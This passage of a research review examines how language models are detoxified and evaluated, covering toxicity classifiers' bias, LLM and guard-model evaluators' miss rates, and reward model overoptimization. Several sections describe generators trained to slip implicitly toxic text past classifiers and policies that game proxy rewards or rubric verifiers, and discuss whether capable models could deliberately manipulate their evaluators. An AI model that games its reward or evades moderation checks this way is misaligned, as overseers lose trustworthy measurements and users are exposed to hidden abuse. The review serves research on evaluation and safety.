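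A developer who kept optimizing at this point would increasingly be training the model to avoid those words. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the score further would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

### What the model could no longer write

Filtering the training data raised the model's loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. With the strictest filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted web text about as well as a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. Some decline is unsurprising after discarding 78% of the documents, but it was larger for some subjects than for others.

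Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, both losses were higher, and the increase was larger for female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterwards.

Dialect had a similar effect. Perspective scored 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. Filtering the training data by Perspective score raised the model's loss more on African-American English, which a model trained on unfiltered data already predicted less well.

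The classifier's bias also distorted the evaluation. When Welbl and colleagues used the tweets as prompts, the filtered model had a toxicity probability of 22% for African-American English and 14% for the other dialect. Human raters found no such difference. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, a gap smaller than either standard error (0.03 and 0.04). A developer who trusted the classifier's scores would have tried to fix a disparity that probably came from the classifier.

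Loss can also understate the damage. Suppose an output filter lets flagged text through with a probability of at least ε. On a text of n tokens, Welbl and colleagues prove, the filter can raise the loss per token by no more than

−(ln ε) / n

A filter that passed flagged text only once in 100 million attempts would add at most 0.18 per token to the model's loss on a 100-token text. That is less than the difference in loss between the 1.4-billion- and 417-million-parameter models. If the filter wrongly flagged every mention of women, the model would almost never write about them, but its loss would barely rise.

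Faal and colleagues tried to correct the problem in the reward by training their classifier to recognize references to gender, religion, race and sexual orientation alongside toxicity, so that it would be less likely to confuse the two. Reinforcement learning with this classifier as the reward lowered Perspective scores on prompts about every gender, racial and religious group they tested. But a model can get a low score by changing the subject whenever a prompt mentions a minority, so these results don't show that the trained model could still write about minorities.

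### A separate test for implicit toxicity

Welbl and colleagues' raters judged toxicity in general, while *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity.

Their own method, IF-Guide, works on the training data. An influence function estimates how much a piece of training data contributed to a given output, without retraining the model. Coalson and colleagues collected toxic completions and traced them back to the training tokens that had made them more probable. They then trained the model from scratch to minimize

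−(sum of log p over ordinary tokens) + λ · (sum of log p over flagged tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. The first part is normal training, and the second penalizes the model for predicting flagged tokens, which made up about 2% of the data.

They compared this method with four others on Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The scores below are expected maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify is an open-source classifier that, according to Coalson and colleagues, learned mostly from explicit toxicity. The implicit-toxicity classifier is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on ToxiGen.

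| Method | What guided it | Detoxify | Implicit-toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.585 | 0.548 |
| Word filtering | List of banned words | 0.458 | 0.450 |
| Toxicity filtering | Detoxify | 0.375 | 0.404 |
| DPO | Published preference pairs | 0.437 | 0.401 |
| RAD | GPT-2 reward model | 0.162 | 0.286 |
| IF-Guide | Detoxify, which picked the toxic completions | 0.118 | 0.245 |

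The implicit toxicity score fell along with the Detoxify score under every method, and it did so again on the three other models and two other prompt sets that Coalson and colleagues tried. If optimization had only made toxicity implicit, the implicit score should have stayed level or risen.

The methods guided by Detoxify or a word list are the clearest test because those guides are known to focus on overt abuse, whereas the preference pairs and RAD's reward model may also have covered subtler toxicity. Even removing documents with banned words lowered the implicit score by 18%, presumably because documents with slurs also tend to contain subtler contempt.

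But the implicit score usually fell by less. IF-Guide reduced the Detoxify score by 80% and the implicit score by 55%, and RAD reduced them by 72% and 48%. Only DPO reduced both by about the same proportion. A developer who looked only at the Detoxify score would usually have overestimated the improvement, as with Wen and colleagues' variant that rewarded only a low classifier score.

A classifier's score can't establish how much implicit toxicity remained, because a classifier that detects implicit toxicity may also respond to open abuse. Part of the drop in the score could therefore come from removing slurs. Non-toxic prompts give a somewhat more reliable measurement because they are less likely to lead to open abuse. On those prompts, IF-Guide still halved the implicit toxicity score, from 0.354 to 0.172.

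Shared blind spots are harder to rule out. A similar RoBERTa model trained on ToxiGen missed 69% of the toxic replies that Wen and colleagues' generator produced even before reinforcement learning. The implicit score could have fallen even if detoxification left mainly toxicity of that kind, or created more of it. Coalson and colleagues did not have anyone read the completions, and they acknowledge that such classifiers have difficulty with subtle toxicity.

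Their generators were also poorly suited to producing toxicity that a classifier would miss. The largest in this test had about a billion parameters, and each completion was at most 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for irony or insinuation. Wen and colleagues found that larger generators evaded classifiers more often, so a much larger model would be a more demanding test.

### A replication in 2026

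Newer evidence does not fill that gap. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the DExperts experiment on GPT-2 Small and measured toxicity only with Perspective. On a subset of RealToxicityPrompts, 95.8% of the original model's continuations scored below 0.5, and DExperts raised that share to 100%.

The absence of toxic continuations is a little surprising. In the original experiment, with the smallest experts, 11.8% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation among 25, so on average at least one continuation in about 210 was toxic. Surana and colleagues drew one continuation per prompt, so a small or easy sample might explain why they found none, as might differences in the model and settings.

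They then used prompts from ToxiGen, which are meant to elicit implicit hate, and 98.5% of the steered continuations scored below 0.5. They describe the drop from 100% as a robustness gap but give no figure for GPT-2 without DExperts on the same prompts, so the method may have removed most of the toxicity those prompts would otherwise have produced, or very little. The ToxiGen continuations could also be longer, up to 30 tokens instead of 20. Perspective detects implicit toxicity poorly, so the true failure rate was probably above 1.5%.

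DExperts made generation about ten times slower, taking 2 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. On the ToxiGen prompts it took 3.2 seconds, which Surana and colleagues interpret as the method doing more work on difficult prompts and still failing. Length is a simpler explanation, because 50% more tokens would take 3 seconds at the same speed. The slowdown is a practical reason to avoid the method in a chatbot, but a test on a 2019 model is weak evidence of how detoxification would work on a current one.

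### Why false alarms do more damage here than misses

Rewarding a model only for low scores gives it little incentive to hide toxicity, which is why Wen and colleagues had to reward toxicity as well. But training for low scores can still leave in place implicit toxicity that the model already produced. If a classifier gives a veiled insult the same score as a harmless remark, the model has no incentive to remove the insult. Veiled insults may then remain as common as before while open abuse disappears, and so make up a larger share of the remaining toxicity. That would explain why the implicit scores in Coalson and colleagues' comparison fell by less than the Detoxify scores. Evasion training, by contrast, makes implicit toxicity more common.

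When the classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence about gay people, the reward itself causes harm by penalizing that sentence as if it were abuse. If a generator is instead rewarded for flagged text, it can learn to produce a small hate-speech classifier's false positives, though using a stronger safety model as the scorer reduces this. It is also harder to notice that a model has stopped writing about some groups or in some dialects than to notice evasion. A careful reader can spot a veiled insult in an output, but can't tell from any single output what the model has stopped writing. To find out, developers have to compare it with the original model, separately for each group and dialect.

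All this assumes that nothing else in the reward favours toxic text. Developers might also reward a chatbot for being agreeable, for example, and a reply can be toxic simply because it agrees with a toxic message. Rewarding both agreement and low toxicity scores could then unintentionally encourage such replies.

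## Large language models as toxicity evaluators

Davinci003, the one general language model that Wen and colleagues tested, missed 63% of the implicit toxicity. Much stronger models from 2026 also miss a great deal, and training a generator can still raise their miss rates. This suggests that small size and poor training were not the only reasons the classifiers of 2023 missed implicit toxicity. Some of the largest 2026 models miss more than an 8-billion-parameter model does, so the problem probably has more to do with a model's threshold for calling text toxic, and how much of the conversation it receives, than with its ability to understand an insult.

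### Seven evaluators on Chinese text

Kang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write implicitly toxic replies in Chinese. They then tested two commercial moderation services, from Tencent and Baidu, and five language models on its replies. None of these evaluators had scored the model's text during its training. For comparison, they also ran all seven on five public datasets of toxic posts. The figures below are miss rates in percent, and the first column averages the five datasets.

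| Evaluator | Public posts | Generated, before reinforcement learning | Generated, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 80.5 | 84.1 | 91.8 |
| Baidu | 82.7 | 83.7 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.6 | 70.9 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.8 | 55.9 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8 | 55.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.6 | 32.6 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 41.6 |

Every miss rate rose by 7 to 14 points over the later stages of training. With 725 toxic replies before reinforcement learning and over a thousand afterwards, chance can't explain increases of this size. This is better evidence of transfer than Wen and colleagues had, because only one of their held-out classifiers clearly got worse. The generator outpaced all seven evaluators, if outpacing an evaluator just means that its verdicts get worse as training goes on.

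But most of the misses do not come from that training. GPT, Claude and Gemini missed between 40% and 68% of the toxic posts in each public dataset, and nobody had optimized those posts against a language model. GPT-5.4 did barely better on them than on the replies the generator wrote before reinforcement learning.

### Larger evaluators did not do better

The generator was almost certainly far smaller than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-8B, an evaluator the same size as the generator, missed fewer toxic replies than any of these three models. It would be odd for a small model to flag more of the replies if they were too subtle for the large models to understand.

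Size is only a rough guide to ability, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B may have seen more Chinese internet slang in training, which would make this a coverage gap. But size didn't help much within the Qwen3 family either. When Kang and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, the 14-billion model had the highest miss rate on every kind of text, at 65.1% on the final replies. The 32-billion model missed 51.0%, still more than the 8-billion model.

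The large models also missed text that needed little interpretation. Kang and colleagues sorted the replies by the kind of abuse they came from. Before reinforcement learning, Claude missed 40% of those that came from direct attacks, GPT-5.4 44% and Gemini 58%. Some of these replies were open insults. Models this capable should be able to recognize an open insult in Chinese, so they probably classed ordinary rudeness as acceptable.

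The evaluators also received each reply without its conversation, whereas the human raters considered both. One published example, a reply about an employer who hires by looks, answers a question about discrimination against women graduates. Without the question, it could pass for a complaint about the employer. Giving the evaluators the conversation would show how many of the misses came from its absence. The missing context could not explain much of the failure on the public datasets, since most of those posts had no conversation attached.

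The clearest evidence on coverage and definitions comes from fine-tuning. When prompted as an evaluator, Qwen3-8B missed an average of 31.6% of the toxic public posts. After Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on a balanced mixture of the five public training sets, its accuracy on the test sets averaged 90.83%. Two thirds of the test posts were toxic, so the miss rate would have been below 14% even if every error had been a miss. The model was evidently large enough to learn the distinction. Before fine-tuning, it lacked examples or the annotators' standard, and fine-tuning supplies both at once.

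They trained another copy on the generator's toxic replies and harmless public posts. This defender averaged 91.97%, 1.14 points more than the control, the copy trained on the public mixture. The whole gain came from one cyberbullying dataset, where the defender scored 93.73% and the control 84.93%. On the other four datasets, the defender averaged 91.5% and the control 92.3%. The test sets contained only public posts, so these figures don't measure whether the defender would catch text newly optimized to evade it. Testing that would require repeated rounds of attack and retraining.

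### The false-alarm rates that would settle it

Kang and colleagues report no false-alarm rates for the seven evaluators, so a low miss rate could just reflect over-flagging, as with Wen and colleagues' retrained classifier. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates how well an evaluator distinguishes two kinds of text from how readily it flags text.

Suppose that an evaluator forms an internal toxicity score for each reply and flags whatever exceeds a cut-off. Suppose also that the scores of toxic and harmless replies follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is then

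d′ = z(share of toxic replies flagged) − z(share of harmless replies flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. Moving the cut-off changes both shares but leaves d′ the same.

GPT-5.4 flagged 31% of the final toxic replies. If it would also flag 31% of harmless replies, its d′ is zero and it can't distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones, as one would expect from a severe capability gap. If it would flag only 1% of harmless replies, its d′ is about 1.8, and it would score a random toxic reply above a random harmless one about 90% of the time. In that case, a strict cut-off would account for much of its miss rate.

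The same calculation applies to Qwen3-8B's apparent lead. If GPT-5.4 wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and Qwen3-8B wrongly flags 14%, the two are equally good at telling toxic replies from harmless ones, and Qwen3-8B leads only because it flags replies more readily. If both wrongly flag 5%, Qwen3-8B is the better evaluator.

The harmless replies would have to come from the same generator and deal with the same provocative subjects, because any evaluator can recognize that a reply on a bland subject is harmless. Even then, a low false-alarm rate wouldn't rule out a capability gap. An evaluator could understand a third of the toxic replies perfectly and the rest not at all. Bell curves of equal width would describe such an evaluator's scores poorly, and lowering its cut-off would help very little.

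### Misses and false alarms in English

Some English tests report both misses and false alarms. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services with data from 2024, tested Perspective on a human-checked part of ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate. Perspective missed 75.4% of the toxic statements and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. It scored a random toxic statement above a random harmless one 82.9% of the time. Assuming the scores follow bell curves, a lower cut-off could have reduced the miss rate to around 25%, but the false-alarm rate would have risen to about the same level. The choice of threshold therefore explains a large part of the failure, but a large part would have remained at the lower cut-off.

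Google's general text moderation service had the opposite fault. On a set of mostly explicit comments, it missed only 1.8% of the toxic ones, the lowest rate of the five, but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones.

A prompted language model does better on text that language models wrote. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to relabel 7,838 human-labelled, machine-written statements about social groups. It flagged 91.8% of the hateful statements, but also 748 of about 4,200 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of roughly 18%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.3, so GPT-5-mini separates the two classes fairly well but leans towards flagging. But much of the hate in this collection is explicit, so it is an easier test than Kang and colleagues' replies.

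The statements came from six language models of very different ability. *HateBench* (2025), which introduced the collection, reported that existing detectors had more trouble with hate from newer models, as one would expect if generators were outpacing detectors. GPT-5-mini's results only partly fit that pattern. It disagreed with the human labels on 6.2% of GPT-3.5's statements and 16.7% of GPT-4's, but on 28.9% of those from OPT, a much weaker model from Meta. Becker and colleagues note that the smaller models sometimes produced nonsense, and a judge can make mistakes on nonsensical statements as well as subtle ones.

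Detecting hate speech is harder on real social media. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day on Twitter. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision (the share of flagged texts that are really hateful). The best conventional classifiers also failed to achieve both high precision and high recall at any cut-off.

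Precision is low partly because hateful tweets are rare, as with the false alarms that remained after detoxification. On average across languages, only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, so if an evaluator caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged just 5% of the rest, about one in 20 flagged tweets would be hateful. The conventional classifiers ranked tweets well by comparison, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. They are useful for deciding what a human moderator should read first, but a poor basis for deleting tweets automatically.

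Language models also share a weakness with the older classifiers. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, observe that language models tend to overreact to toxic wording and to mentions of vulnerable groups. As a result, they flag harmless statements and still miss veiled hostility, so moving the cut-off can't fix both errors.

### Hostility that depends on an inference

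A capability gap is most plausible where the text never states its hateful conclusion. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) created such cases in *SoftHateBench* by having a language model recast hateful English posts as reasonable-sounding arguments with the same conclusion. They also produced more veiled versions. The table gives the percentage each evaluator flagged as hate.

| Evaluator | Original posts | Recast as arguments | Most veiled version |
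|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 24.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7 | 48.9 | 10.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 42.0 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 42.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 0.6 |

These results exaggerate the evaluators' failure because people didn't find all of this text hateful either. In a sample of 500 sets, a majority of three annotators could infer a hostile position from 85% of the recast posts and 64% of the most veiled ones. An evaluator that agreed perfectly with those annotators would flag only about 64% of the most veiled posts, so GPT-5-mini's 49.8% is closer to human performance than it looks, though LlamaGuard3-1B's 0.6% is still very poor.

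DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the most veiled versions but flagged only a quarter of them. GPT-3.5-turbo had similar trouble detecting its own toxic replies in 2023. Implying a known conclusion is easier than inferring it from the text, so a model can write insinuations that it wouldn't detect.

Su and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the unstated premise to the most veiled posts, which raised the share that Qwen3-4B flagged from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that models fail because they don't reconstruct the reasoning. This result is the best evidence in the section for a capability gap. It also counts against a definition gap, since the model readily applied the label once the premise was explicit. But such a premise may say outright that a group harms the community, and a text that includes it is no longer implicitly hateful. The experimenters had nearly given the model the answer,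 as with the written analysis that helped Davinci003.

A more natural remedy is to have the model work out the implication before it answers. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that this step-by-step reasoning significantly improves detection on subtle datasets. But in Su and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-20B, the model built for reasoning, flagged fewer veiled posts than Gemma3-4B, which is a fifth of its size, so generic reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee better detection. Their benchmark leaves out false alarms, however, so Gemma3-4B may have done better by flagging too much. It also flagged more of the original posts than any other evaluator.

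### What guard models learn

The last three evaluators in that table are guard models, which developers fine-tune for moderation. A typical guard model reads a user's message, a chatbot's reply or both, then generates a one-word verdict. A guard model that receives the whole exchange doesn't have the kind of information gap found in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

Guard models do well on the tests their developers favour. *RSafe* (2025) cites a false-alarm rate of 4% and an F1 of 0.939 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on internal English tests. It also reports that GuardReasoner-8B, which reasons before giving a verdict, beat Llama Guard 3 by 20.84% in average F1 over 13 safety benchmarks, and GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning by 5.74%. Because F1 also counts false alarms, this result supports reasoning more strongly than a detection rate alone would. But safety benchmarks cover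 many kinds of harm, and a guard model that recognizes a request for dangerous instructions may still fail to flag a sneer.

Part of the problem may come from training guard models to give a one-word verdict. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that this objective rewards any feature that happens to separate safe from unsafe examples. In one demonstration, a phrase about credit card details largely determined the verdict, and moving it elsewhere in the request could reverse the result. They also found that Qwen3Guard was overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.138, meaning its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average. If an overconfident guard model gives a veiled insult almost no chance of being unsafe, lowering the cut-off won't catch it, and the score would give a generator in training little reason to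 avoid such insults.

Even so, a guard model may have learned things that its verdicts don't reflect. In *HatePrototypes* (2025), researchers bypassed the verdicts of a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-Guard and classified texts by comparing the model's internal representations with those of labelled examples. On Sap and colleagues' posts, macro-F1, which averages the F1 for hateful and harmless text, rose from 52.14 to 70.33. The researchers did not fine-tune the model, so it must already have contained the information. LLaMA-Guard was trained to detect unsafe content in general, which may not include demeaning stereotypes. A macro-F1 of 70 is still mediocre, so a model this small may also have a real capability gap.

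### Where people draw the line

Tonneau and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which tweets were hateful. Of the 423 tweets in one analysis that at least one of three annotators called hateful, 254 were called hateful by two or more, and only 103 by all three. An evaluator that flagged only those 103 would match the annotators' unanimous verdicts but miss 59% of the tweets that a majority called hateful. That miss rate is higher than GPT-5.4's average on the public Chinese datasets.

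Disagreement of this sort can't explain Kang and colleagues' results on generated text, because their three raters agreed closely about how harmful the replies were (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They gave the final replies an average harmfulness score of 3.97 out of 5. But three people with the same background and the same written criteria can agree and still apply a broader definition of harm than a moderation service does. One of the published replies, for example, only mocks an unnamed commenter for having nothing useful to say, and most platforms would leave it up.

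Language models don't share a single definition either. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), different models often disagree markedly about the same content. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) instructed four language models to adopt various personality types and found that this changed their verdicts on the same posts. A new personality is unlikely to have made a model better at understanding insults, so at least some of the change probably came from a shift in its standard for what counts as hateful.

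Claude's results depend heavily on the test. It did not flag two thirds of Kang and colleagues' final replies, which looks permissive. But *Explain the Flag* (2026), which tested systems built on Claude and on Llama-based models in English, French and Greek, describes its system as quick to flag. The system performed better under a strict treatment of borderline texts than under a permissive one. The languages, prompts and perhaps the versions of Claude differed, so neither result gives a general miss rate for the model.

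Some developers now let users decide how strict a guard model should be. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes one that labels content safe, controversial or unsafe to suit different tolerances. Such a model's miss rate on implicit toxicity could change severalfold depending on whether the tester counts "controversial" as a detection.

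## Measuring overoptimization against a trusted reward model

Most toxicity experiments report how often an evaluator fails before and after training but don't track a trusted score in between, so they can't show whether more training would have helped or done harm. Gao and colleagues tracked a trusted "gold" reward while optimizing a policy against a proxy reward. The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Larger reward models delayed the fall. Larger policies did not make it happen sooner, which fits poorly with the idea that evaluators fail because generators outgrow them. Results from later experiments with bigger models agree on the effect of reward model size but not on the effect of policy size.

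### A model in place of the human judges

Gao and colleagues' gold model had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

1. A model from the GPT-3 family, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing.
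3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the rest.
4. The researchers optimized a policy against one proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

Reward scores have no natural zero, so they shifted each model's scores to give the starting policy an average of 0. They also scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

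One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which it scored far above the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about potholes. The gold model gave it 0.55, slightly more than the sponge, though most people would prefer the sponge. Scores on a single question are erratic, and only averages over many questions follow a smooth curve.

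### The shape of the curve

The fitted formulas use the square root of the KL divergence as the distance from the starting policy, d = √KL. The gold reward R is then

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the data, separately for each method. Roughly, a is how well optimization pays at the start, and b is how strongly the returns diminish and then reverse. (This b is unrelated to β, the weight on the KL penalty.)

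For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks where its slope, a − b ln d − b, equals zero. At that point, ln d = a/b − 1 and the gold reward is b · d. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.

| a | b | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | d where gold returns to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 7.39 |
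| 1 | 0.4 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 12.18 |

Cutting b by a fifth raises the best attainable gold reward by about a third, and lets the policy reach almost three times the KL divergence before more training lowers the gold reward. This peak can't be detected from the proxy reward, which kept climbing in the experiment, eventually in rough proportion to d.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning formula near the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

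KL divergence was a poor way to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before, so reinforcement learning uses much more KL for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The same problem affects comparisons between the detoxification results. Faal and colleagues' KL target for reinforcement learning was about 28 times the most that Welbl and colleagues' output filter could use, but it did not necessarily mean 28 times the optimization pressure.

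### Evaluator size, generator size and the penalty

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, larger proxies gave later and higher peaks. In the reinforcement learning fits, the coefficient *a* was the same for every proxy, while *b* fell smoothly as proxy size increased (second row of the table).

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

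Among Kang and colleagues' evaluators, by contrast, larger models often missed more toxicity. The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues' proxies were all trained on the same judge's labels, while Kang and colleagues' evaluators were only prompted. A larger model may generalize better from labels it has seen, but it can't infer from its size alone what a particular group of annotators counts as toxic.

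The policy-size test compared a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to one with 6 billion. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. But the two policies' gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. If larger policies were better at finding a reward model's flaws, the 6-billion-parameter policy's gold reward should have peaked at a lower KL divergence, or its gap should have been wider.

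Gao and colleagues ran this test with a 12-million-parameter proxy, much smaller than either policy, and found similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other. Making the generator larger than its evaluator, at least in parameter count, therefore had no visible effect.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, which they acknowledge is too few to establish a trend, and neither policy was larger than the gold model. Their test was still cleaner than Wen and colleagues', in which larger generators evaded classifiers more often but may also have had larger reward models. One explanation Gao and colleagues offer is that a larger policy models the human demonstrations better, which improves its starting point without increasing the pressure on the reward model.

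The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. At a given divergence from the initial policy, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep a policy near the peak gold reward, but a developer needs some trusted score to locate that peak.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

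Gao and colleagues explained the fall using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial.

A regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent random error. The outputs with the highest proxy scores will then tend to be good ones with lucky errors. If both quantities follow bell curves, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average,

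Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

points of gold reward. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. That is disappointing but harmless, because the gold reward never stops rising. Since it did fall in the experiment, noise of this simple kind can't be the whole explanation.

An extremal effect occurs when optimization pushes outputs beyond the range in which the proxy was reliable, as in the earlier example of answers that get longer until the added text is just padding. Gao and colleagues think this caused most of the fall, and so most of b. They also think b was smaller for larger reward models because those models scored unfamiliar outputs more reliably.

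In a causal effect, the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For instance, informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. On a graph, this would look much like a regressional effect.

An adversarial effect requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this effect because their models were not capable enough. They advise caution in extrapolating from the fitted trends, which may break down once models are capable enough. This matters most for the reassuring result on policy size. The strongest reason to fear that capable generators will outpace their evaluators is that they might learn to manipulate those evaluators deliberately, and the experiment could not test that.

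Wen and colleagues' full reward produced something that looks adversarial, since the generator became better at getting toxic text past a classifier. But the researchers supplied the conflicting goal, and the generator could pursue it without any notion of a classifier. Their low-score variant is closer to Gao and colleagues' setup. In that variant, a classifier that barely responds to irony or insinuation would cause an extremal effect, since Gao and colleagues' definition of extremal includes a proxy's neglect of relevant features.

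### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization can occur with direct preference optimization (DPO) even though it has no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method and used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

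The win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting points. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter model often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the win rate rises and then falls, but it only weakly supports either formula.

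The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest much less. This looks like the opposite of a generator outgrowing its evaluator, but DPO can't separate the two roles. Its policy implies a reward for each output,

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

so the policy is also its own reward model, and a larger one improves both at once. The implied rewards of the smaller models also tracked the length of a summary more closely, which suggests that weak models rely more on simple features.

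### Newer tests of size

The benefit of large reward models has held up in later work. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher.

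The evidence on policy size is mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. For each question, a rubric listed what a good answer should contain, and a language model, the verifier, marked which points the policy's answer covered. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the trusted score. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders typically agree with one another.

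Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rubric points for which the policy had just begun to get credit and measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and a 7-billion-parameter policy, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. These results support Gao and colleagues' finding across three policy sizes, with a much more capable reference judge.

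With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score under the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still improving when training ended.

A better verifier did not make the rubric adequate. Judges who had the rubric preferred the strong-verifier policy to the original model, but judges without it preferred the original and rated the trained policy lower on correctness, conciseness and relevance. Whether a run counts as overoptimized can therefore depend on which score is trusted. Comparing the strong verifier with the weak one measures only errors in applying the rubric, so it misses faults the rubric doesn't cover, such as padding when the rubric leaves out brevity.

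Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report a different result for policy size in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold ratings of the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, which lasted roughly 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy's ratings peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy's around step 130.

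This is what one would expect if larger generators exhausted an evaluator sooner. But the horizontal axis is training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared their policies at equal KL divergence. The 8-billion-parameter policy may have moved further with each step. The larger policy in Gao and colleagues' experiment moved less per step, and Raychev and colleagues' KL records are too incomplete to show which happened here. Their uncertainty estimates also leave out variation between training runs, so an unusual run could account for part of the pattern.

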